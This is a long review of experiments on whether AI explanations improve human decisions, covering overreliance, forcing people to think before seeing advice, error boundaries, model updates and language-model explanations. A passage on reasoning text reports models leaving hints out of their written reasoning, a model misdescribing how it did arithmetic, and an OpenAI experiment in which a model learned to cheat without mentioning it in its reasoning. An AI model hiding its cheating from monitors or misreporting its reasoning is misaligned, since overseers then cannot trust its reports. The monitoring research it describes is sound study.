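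Publication dates cannot separate these causes. Of the 82 studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, 80 appeared in 2019 or later, after deep learning had spread, DARPA had begun funding research on explanation and the data-protection law had taken effect. Comparing the funding acknowledgements of explanation papers with those of other machine-learning papers would test DARPA's influence, and comparing European with American research before and after 2018 would roughly test the law's influence. The older HCI tradition and the newer pressures probably account for different parts of the literature. On Abdul and colleagues' map, the work on agents and sensing builds on earlier research on intelligibility, while interpretable machine learning has few links to that research and developed alongside deep learning.

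## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Much of the research on explainable AI assumes that people can better tell good advice from bad when they see why a model gave it. Few papers on explanation methods test this with experiments, but HCI researchers have done so since about 2013, with fairly consistent results. Explanations often change how people feel about a system and how readily they accept its advice, but they improve decisions much less often.

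### The standard experiment and its measures

Researchers collect cases with known answers, such as flats whose sale price is on record, and randomly assign participants to decide alone, with a model's advice, or with the advice and an explanation. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the advice, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding the explanation. Researchers also need the model's score on the same cases, because people who do better with advice than without it may still do worse than the model alone. When people with advice outperform both the model alone and people working alone, researchers call the result complementary performance.

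Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Overreliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept. Researchers measure how well people can simulate a model by asking them to guess its output before they see it and recording the size of the error. They usually measure trust by asking participants to rate how much they agree with a sentence such as "I trust this AI's suggestions".

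Trust ratings measure users' attitudes, which can differ from behaviour such as overreliance. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) criticise researchers for often confusing the two. They also describe an early example that Bauhs and Cooke presented at the CHI conference in 1994. Information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its actual reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

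Trust can rise while accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a model advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and answers 80 correctly.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |

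With the explanation, people accept six more pieces of good advice and six more pieces of bad advice, so nothing is gained. If *q* is the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

accuracy = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*)

An explanation therefore raises accuracy only if *q* times the rise in *r* exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rise in *w*. When the model is right 95 per cent of the time, almost anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. So an experiment with a very accurate model and unskilled participants can show a benefit from explanations even though nobody became better at spotting mistakes.

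### How much to explain

Some early experiments tested how much an explanation should contain. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished soundness from completeness, which designers tend to treat as one property. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. If a music service says it chose a song for its tempo when it actually weighed seven features, its explanation is neither very sound nor very complete.

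The researchers built a working music recommender that compared each participant with about 200,000 listeners on the website Last.fm, then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computing background listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. One group's explanations were high in both soundness and completeness, another's were medium in both, and the remaining two groups' were high in one and low in the other. They scored each person's mental model, meaning their idea of how the recommender worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

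In Kulesza and colleagues' study, three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, and most of the group with medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overload people. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, but very unsound explanations reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from a group that read a simplified account attributing each song to a single feature. One member of that group couldn't understand why only loudness kept coming up. Every participant, even the best informed, assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a sheet listing its inputs.

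These results are only suggestive, because each group had four or five people. The scoring also favoured people who received fuller explanations, because it gave credit for describing processes that the other groups had read less about. Participants didn't have to make any decisions with the recommender's help, so the study shows that people can learn how a system works from a long explanation, but not that this knowledge is useful to them.

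Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied trust among 103 online learners whose grades were at stake. Fellow students marked their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks for harsh or careless markers. Some learners saw only their final grade. Others also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw that explanation along with the original marks and how the algorithm had changed them. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given their own essay.

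| Average trust (0 to 6) | Grade only | Account of the adjustment | Account and original marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who got about what they expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Disappointed learners | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |

The short account of the algorithm closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners, but adding the original marks reopened it. Kizilcec concluded that transparency should be neither too little nor too much. This may be true for designers who want to maintain trust, but the study did not measure whether the grades deserved it. The short account described the algorithm as a correction for bias, which is reassuring, while the original marks gave disappointed learners something specific to object to. If the adjustment had treated some of them badly, the version that lowered trust would have been more useful. The six groups also averaged only about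 17 people each, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

A more recent experiment suggests that how detail is presented matters as well as how much there is. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared summaries with detailed explanations, shown either all at once or in layers that people opened one at a time. People who opened the layers took in much more information than those who read a summary, but reported a similar mental load. People shown the full detail all at once did not reliably write better critiques than those shown a summary. Participants found the summaries comfortable to use, which is a reason not to choose a design on comfort ratings alone.

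### Simple models with visible workings

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test of whether people decide better with a simple model whose workings they can see. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each flat, much as the spam filter added up word weights. Some participants had a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group could see the weights. The researchers chose flats for which all versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception near the end, so differences in behaviour came from how the model looked.

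Participants who saw the two-fact model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people whose eight-fact model was hidden. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's, even though the model was better than they were on ordinary flats and they would have done well to copy it. The second experiment repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth. Their estimates were again no closer to the model's, but the difference in confidence did not reappear, so it may have been a fluke.

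The result for unusual flats was more troubling. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In each of the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who saw only its estimate, even though the weights showed the reason for the mistake.

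In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that a model existed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves after they see the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also didn't differ between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. But people who could see the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the weights had drawn attention away from the flat itself. They tested this in the fourth experiment by adding a red notice about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the notice, visible weights again made people worse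 at correcting the price. With it, everyone corrected more, and the researchers found no significant difference between visible and hidden weights.

The notice worked by drawing attention to the flat, so a designer could add a similar one to an opaque model, given a way to detect unusual cases. Visible weights did help the researchers, who found the flaw by reading them and used it to design the unusual flats. The experiment shows only that weights did not help laypeople price a single flat, whereas someone checking a model before release can study its weights for a week.

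### Whether explanations add anything to advice

Two experiments changed the debate in 2021. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at CHI in 2021, first examined eight earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. None of them showed people with a model's advice outperforming the model alone. In one, participants spotting fake hotel reviews scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with help, but the model scored 87 per cent. Any explanation that made these participants follow the model's advice more often would have improved their results, and using the model alone would have improved the results further.

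Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants saw the model's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the interface highlighted the words behind the answer, and for logic questions it showed a written argument. Some explanations covered only the model's answer, while others also covered its second choice. For the reviews, the researchers also tried highlights selected by a person.

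People who had the model's advice beat both the model and people working alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent, those who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights scored 88 per cent. No kind of explanation was significantly better than showing the answer and confidence alone in any task, and highlights selected by a person were no better than the model's. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, such explanations slightly improved people's decisions when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this was because most people found those mistakes easy to see and learned to discount the model.

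In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) considered whether people fail to benefit from explanations because they hardly read them. As a remedy, they borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These are steps, such as checklists, that make people stop and think when making a decision. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the ingredients and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

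Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The analysis included 199 people.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Found the richest ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
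| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient far less often than people who had no AI. Forcing them to think narrowed this gap, but overall accuracy did not improve, because the forced group was slightly less accurate when the AI was right. People who trusted the AI more did worse on its mistakes, so trust ratings would have misled designers who relied on them. The benefit of forcing was larger among people who enjoy mental effort, whose share of fully correct swaps on the AI's mistakes rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

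Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting the same AI advice. Every group with an AI had access to explanations, so the experiment had no group with suggestions alone for comparison. It therefore cannot show that explanations cause overreliance, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that they do. The evidence that explanations themselves increase acceptance of wrong answers comes from other studies, including that of Bansal and colleagues.

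*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. Measured against the better of the two, combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. On average they lost in decision-making tasks, and showed a small gain in creative tasks that was not statistically reliable.

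The meta-analysis found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together between studies that provided explanations and studies that did not. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than a single experiment that assigns explanations at random, because the studies also differ in task, model and participants. The meta-analysis includes few experiments with conversational language models, since most of the research was done before they became widespread.

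### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that the experiments tested the wrong kind. Most explanations in these studies describe how the model reached its answer, and a person can understand that without learning whether the answer is right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked with Bansal, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer. In a clear example from a Microsoft collection of interface designs, the AI's answer is that a maze has a way out, and its explanation is a drawing of the path. Solving the maze may take minutes, but following the path takes seconds, and if it passes through a wall, the answer is wrong.

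In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with 731 people whether explanations reduce overreliance. They proposed that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. Showing the path through a maze reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, but made little difference when it was easy, since people could solve easy mazes anyway. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. The study is good evidence that explanations can help, although few everyday questions have an answer that people can verify by looking at a line on a picture.

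This account fits many of the earlier results. A list of weights lets a buyer confirm the model's arithmetic, which did not need checking, but does not help the buyer judge whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom flat. Highlighting words in a beer review saves little effort, since participants took only about 17 seconds to judge a review, and it can lead readers to miss contrary evidence further down. A persuasive argument for the wrong answer to a logic question may make that answer harder to check.

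The meal results are harder to reconcile with the defence. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, the list left out the richest one. People could easily have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph, but those who were shown the explanation immediately found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. Making an answer easy to check is apparently not enough if people don't know what to check or have no reason to bother.

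Another defence of explanations is that the tasks and participants were unrealistic, but participants' poor motivation can explain only some of the results. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus only for the best performer in each batch. They had to exclude 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. A dietitian with a patient would presumably look more carefully. Bansal and colleagues offered stronger incentives. They paid five cents for each correct review and up to a dollar more for accuracy above 95 per cent, so a participant who caught all eight of the model's mistakes in 50 reviews could earn $1.40 more than one who copied its answers. Average pay was $3.35. With these incentives, participants outperformed the model, but explanations still added nothing.

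Experiments with professionals don't clearly support the defence either. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) extended an earlier experiment in which fraud analysts reviewed transactions, under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. Their conclusions differed sharply from those of the original. The apparent benefit disappeared under the more realistic conditions, and they found no evidence that the explanations they tested were useful.

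### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, but the explanation comes from the same process as the answer and can contain the same mistakes. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe asking ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two. The added dimension was plausible enough that one of the real authors almost missed the error.

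Ehsan and Riedl argue that showing people the inner workings of a language model would not help most of them catch such errors. A school pupil who learns what activates one neuron still doesn't know whether to trust a summary. Ehsan and Riedl want explanations that people can act on, and suggest, for example, breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. This applies the argument about easy checking to language models. It works only if the smaller answers are easy to check and relevant to the larger one, which won't be true of every question.

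In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions after reading a language model's answers, some with explanations and some without. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as highlighted words had done in 2021. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both help readers check an answer, but readers have to notice a contradiction, and models that write more consistently will contradict themselves less often even when they are wrong.

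Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's judgements came closer to its real accuracy. Like the confidence score in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the new wording indicated how far to rely on an answer without giving reasons for it.

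A model's explanation can also misdescribe how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the total while others worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A user could easily check that the answer was correct, but the explanation would have given them a wrong idea of how the model does arithmetic, and so of when it might fail.

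### Reasoning text as an explanation

Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. Many products show users these steps or a summary of them. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it is more plausibly one than an explanation written afterwards. Each token a language model produces depends on the text so far, so the steps can influence the answer, much as notes on paper help a person through a long calculation. But the network also does a great deal of computation for each token that doesn't appear in the text.

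In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much models' written reasoning leaves out. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a complete account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, which is a concern because people find longer explanations more convincing. The models could answer these questions without writing much down, so the results may not apply to harder problems that require a model to write out its reasoning.

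Readers may also misunderstand reasoning text even when it does affect the answer. Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a text influenced a later step, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They read each sentence as following from the one before, as it would in human writing, but the model did not necessarily use the text that way. The experiment did not test whether reading the steps helps people find mistakes in an answer. It may, because people can spot an arithmetical slip in a step whether or not the text accurately records how the model reached its answer.

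Developers are cautious about what a model's written reasoning shows. When Anthropic first displayed Claude's reasoning to users in February 2025, it warned that the text might not show how the model really reached its answers. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued in a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that models have to write down part of their working on difficult tasks, which makes the text worth monitoring for dangerous behaviour. They called this opportunity fragile because changes in training could make the text less informative. OpenAI had already reported an example in March 2025. When it penalised a model in an experiment for writing down plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

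OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published in December 2025, was more favourable. It reported that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. This supports reading the reasoning for warning signs, which is a different use from explaining an answer to a customer. The monitor was another AI model, which can read thousands of pages, and it had the full reasoning text. Since the release of o1, ChatGPT users have generally seen a summary written by a model, so they cannot tell whether an omission comes from the original reasoning or from the summary.

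## Experiments on predicting what a system will do

Most experiments on explanations test what people do with a system's answer once they have it. But people often have to decide beforehand whether to give the system a task at all, which depends on predicting how it will perform. Some researchers have therefore varied how predictable a system is, or measured how well people can tell in advance when it will fail.

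### Accurate toolbars and predictable toolbars

In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman's side argued that software that adapts to its users would confuse them because they could not predict it. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, tested how much predictability matters. In a modified version of Microsoft Word, 23 people saw a picture of a button and had to find and click that button. Every button had a fixed place in a menu. An extra toolbar on the far side of the screen held copies of eight buttons, and its contents changed as people worked. They could either go straight to the menu or check the toolbar first.

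The researchers varied the toolbar's accuracy and predictability separately. Accuracy, meaning how often the toolbar contained the button a person needed, was 50 or 70 per cent. The predictable versions held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants could describe afterwards. The unpredictable versions changed their contents at random, to represent the worst case of an algorithm that nobody can follow. Each participant used all four versions.

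| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Recent buttons, 50% | Recent buttons, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Used the toolbar when it had the button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Knew when it would have the button (1 to 7) | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Found it frustrating (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |

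People worked about a tenth faster with the more accurate toolbar, while predictability had no measurable effect on their speed. Accuracy and predictability each made people feel more in control. People found the random toolbar with 70 per cent accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one with 50 per cent, although Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction.

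Predictability did help a little in one respect. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 16 participants, who looked in vain at the random toolbar 41 per cent of the time and at the predictable one 34 per cent of the time. Since the toolbar lacked the button in 40 per cent of cases on average, people with the predictable version were apparently skipping some of the useless glances. Predictability probably helped so little here because a glance takes only a fraction of a second. It would have helped more if the toolbar had clicked the button for them.

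### Two kinds of mistake

How serious a mistake is also depends on its type. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built two versions of an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. It highlighted sentences it identified as requests, and clicking a highlight added the meeting to the calendar. Participants dealt with 20 emails, of which each version classified ten correctly. One version made eight false positives (highlighting sentences that contained no request) and two false negatives (missing requests), while the other made two false positives and eight false negatives.

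The 325 participants in the analysis estimated that the first version was about 71 per cent accurate and the second about 58 per cent, although both were 50 per cent accurate. They were also more willing to use the first. The researchers had expected the opposite, because designers commonly assume that visible mistakes annoy people more than hidden ones. They suggest that the result reflects the effort needed to recover from each kind of mistake. A person can ignore a wrong highlight, but has to read closely to catch a missed request and then enter the meeting by hand. With a film recommender, people could easily prefer the version that misses more, since nobody notices a good film that it failed to suggest.

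Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to prepare people for the assistant's mistakes. Some participants saw a gauge stating that the assistant was right half the time, others saw example sentences with its verdicts, and others got a slider to adjust how many detections it made. In a separate experiment with 116 people, those who saw the gauge expected an accuracy of about 68 per cent, while those who did not see it expected about 79 per cent. The gauge closed little more than a third of the gap between expected and actual accuracy.

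In the main experiment, these introductions raised acceptance of the version that missed requests from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. They had no detectable effect on acceptance of the other version, which already came close to what people expected. The slider had the clearest effect, although moving it apparently changed nothing in the task, because the researchers had fixed each version's answers in advance. The introductions did not make participants faster or more accurate at handling the emails, and several of the explanation experiments likewise changed people's attitudes without changing their performance.

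### Finding patterns in a random meter

People can also believe they have worked out a system whose output is random. In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), 12 people wrote about recent events that had affected them emotionally, while an on-screen dial, the "E-meter", supposedly measured how positive or negative their writing was. The dial actually moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. The median participant rated its accuracy 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

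Several participants tested the dial. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the dial rise both times, and concluded that it associated family and trust with good feelings. Others excused its errors, for example by saying they had not written enough for it to work with. A few thought it had detected how they really felt beneath what they had written.

Springer and colleagues call this a small pilot. They had no comparison group with a working meter, and they kept changing the system between their first four participants, so the median rating means little. The accounts of testing are more useful. In the toolbar experiment, 11 of 23 people remarked without prompting that a random toolbar was random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable. They could see at once whether it held the button they needed. The pilot's participants could not check the meter so easily, because a dial that fell during a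 cheerful story might be wrong or might have detected something in the story. People's reports that they understand a system are therefore poor evidence that they can predict it, especially when its output is hard to judge as right or wrong.

### Learning where a model fails

A person working with a model only needs to know which cases it gets wrong, and doesn't have to predict every output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Two models with the same accuracy can have very different error boundaries, and one boundary may be much easier to learn than the other.

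A boundary is simple if a short description captures it. A medical model that fails only for young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also fails for old patients with high blood pressure. A boundary is consistent if the model always fails on the cases that fit the description and never on others. If the model fails on only nine in ten young patients with low blood pressure, a doctor who has learned the pattern will sometimes overrule a correct answer.

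Bansal and colleagues tested both properties with a game. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours came down an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A player could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but paid nothing. Since the defects followed a random rule, players could not learn to spot them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays off when

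4 × *p* > 16 × (1 − *p*)

which is true only when *p* is above 0.8.

One player's record shows how she learned when to overrule Marvin, which failed on small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to overrule Marvin on small red circles. This rule was correct but too narrow, and she had no sign of this until she lost money on small blue circles. She learned to overrule Marvin on those too, but soon made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to connect the two cases and stop losing money.

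On average, players did worse when Marvin's failures followed two patterns instead of one, and generally worse when the objects had more visible features. Inconsistent failures hurt performance most when they occurred both inside and outside the pattern. If Marvin failed on some of the cases that fitted the pattern but never on cases outside it, players still improved with practice. When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the cases that fitted and 15 per cent of those that didn't, the share of players making the best choice stayed near half. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's judgement outside the pattern now earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so players had less to gain from learning which cases those were.

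A model's failures can look inconsistent to a user even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose a model fails on patients who have both low blood pressure and a particular blood-test result, but the doctor sees only the blood pressure. To her, the model seems to fail at random among patients with low blood pressure. Opacity about the model's inputs makes its behaviour unpredictable to her, and showing her the blood-test result could help more than explaining any single answer.

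Players had nearly ideal conditions for learning, because they found out after every choice whether Marvin had been right and had no views of their own about the objects. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed. As recently as July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI error.

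Developers can tell users where a model tends to fail instead of leaving them to learn this from its mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes short statements of how a model performs on particular groups of cases. In experiments on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, these statements could improve people's decisions by helping them notice failures and encouraging them to rely on the model where it was more accurate. The method works only for weaknesses that the developer has already found and can describe in terms users recognise.

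### When an update breaks what users have learned

When a developer replaces a model, what users have learned about its error boundary can become false. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study such updates in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. If the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, the new one on 90, and both on 70, compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

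| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Compatibility is 70 divided by 80, or 0.875. The new model has corrected all 20 of the old mistakes but made 10 new ones, all on cases where users had learned to trust the system.

A clerk who knew exactly which 20 of 100 cases the old model gets wrong could do those by hand without error and accept the model's answers on the rest, so all 100 would come out right. If the clerk worked the same way after the update, the ten new mistakes would go through and only 90 cases would come out right, even though the new model gets ten more cases right than the old one. With Marvin's payments, the clerk's earnings would fall from $3.20 to $1.20.

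For models with these accuracies, compatibility is at least 0.875, because there must be at least 70 cases that both models get right. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of such cases would be 72, giving a compatibility of 0.9. If the new model were right in every case where the old one was, compatibility would be 1. When a developer announces only that accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, users cannot tell how compatible the new model is with the old one.

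On datasets from three high-stakes fields, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is an extra penalty during training:

new loss = usual loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model keep more of the old model's successes, but it can lower overall accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that in related experiments, people's results could get worse after an update to a more accurate but incompatible model, as the clerk's did. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to the cases each user meets. In one test on six groups of records, the best version for each group improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 4 to 60 per cent. The groups stood in for users, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

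Compatibility is calculated as if users trusted the old system in every case it got right, though they may have trusted it in only some of them. It also leaves out what users know about the update, even though a clerk given a list of the ten new failures could adjust in a morning.

Companies that run language models online can change them without the user installing anything. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent. Critics replied that a change in a model's response to a particular prompt doesn't prove that it has lost an ability. This is a fair point, but a developer whose product relied on the March version's responses would still have had to repair it.

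### What people infer from one answer

Unlike Marvin, which did a single job, a language model can attempt almost anything, so users have to guess from a few answers which other tasks it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guess the human generalisation function. In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and reasoning puzzles.

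For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Two such questions may have little in common, such as a physics problem and a question about Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs likely to make people revise their estimates, and used more of those. The model could predict the revisions from the text of the questions, which suggests that people generalise in regular ways.

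These guesses affect how well a model performs in use. Vafa and colleagues write a model's accuracy in use as

accuracy in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is question *x*'s share of the work that people give to model *f*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Every model gets the same questions on a benchmark, but in use the mix depends on what people believe each model can do.

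In their example, two models can do arithmetic, and the second can also do calculus with several variables but, oddly, not with one. There are ten questions of each of the three kinds. A user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The user then decides that the second model is good at mathematics, gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers. The second model is more capable, but its accuracy in use is 67 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the first.

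Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts *c*, the first model scores 10 and the second 20 − 10*c*, so the first is better whenever *c* is greater than 1. The survey results follow the same pattern. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when Vafa and colleagues assumed that mistakes did little harm. When they assumed greater harm, the largest models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

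This evidence is indirect because the respondents judged unnamed, hypothetical models without giving them any work. The researchers used people's predicted beliefs to calculate which questions they would have chosen. Each judgement also followed a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds and may learn about the gap in single-variable calculus. The result shows more clearly how people first approach a model than what they believe after a year of using it.

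People seem to predict what an AI can do largely from what would be hard for a person. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, people take this as strong evidence that it is bad in general, although it need not be. For example, someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may stop asking it about tax law, which it might handle well.

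Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether people's judgements of how hard a question is predict whether language models will get it wrong. They compared several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but even the largest models had no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could trust them to make no mistakes. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions.

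The title overstates this slightly, because the larger models also gave more correct answers. They became less reliable in the sense that users had fewer signs of when to doubt them. Schellaert, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, concluded that supervision by users would not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The collection shows that such failures persisted, but not how common they were, because the examples were hand-picked.

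### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

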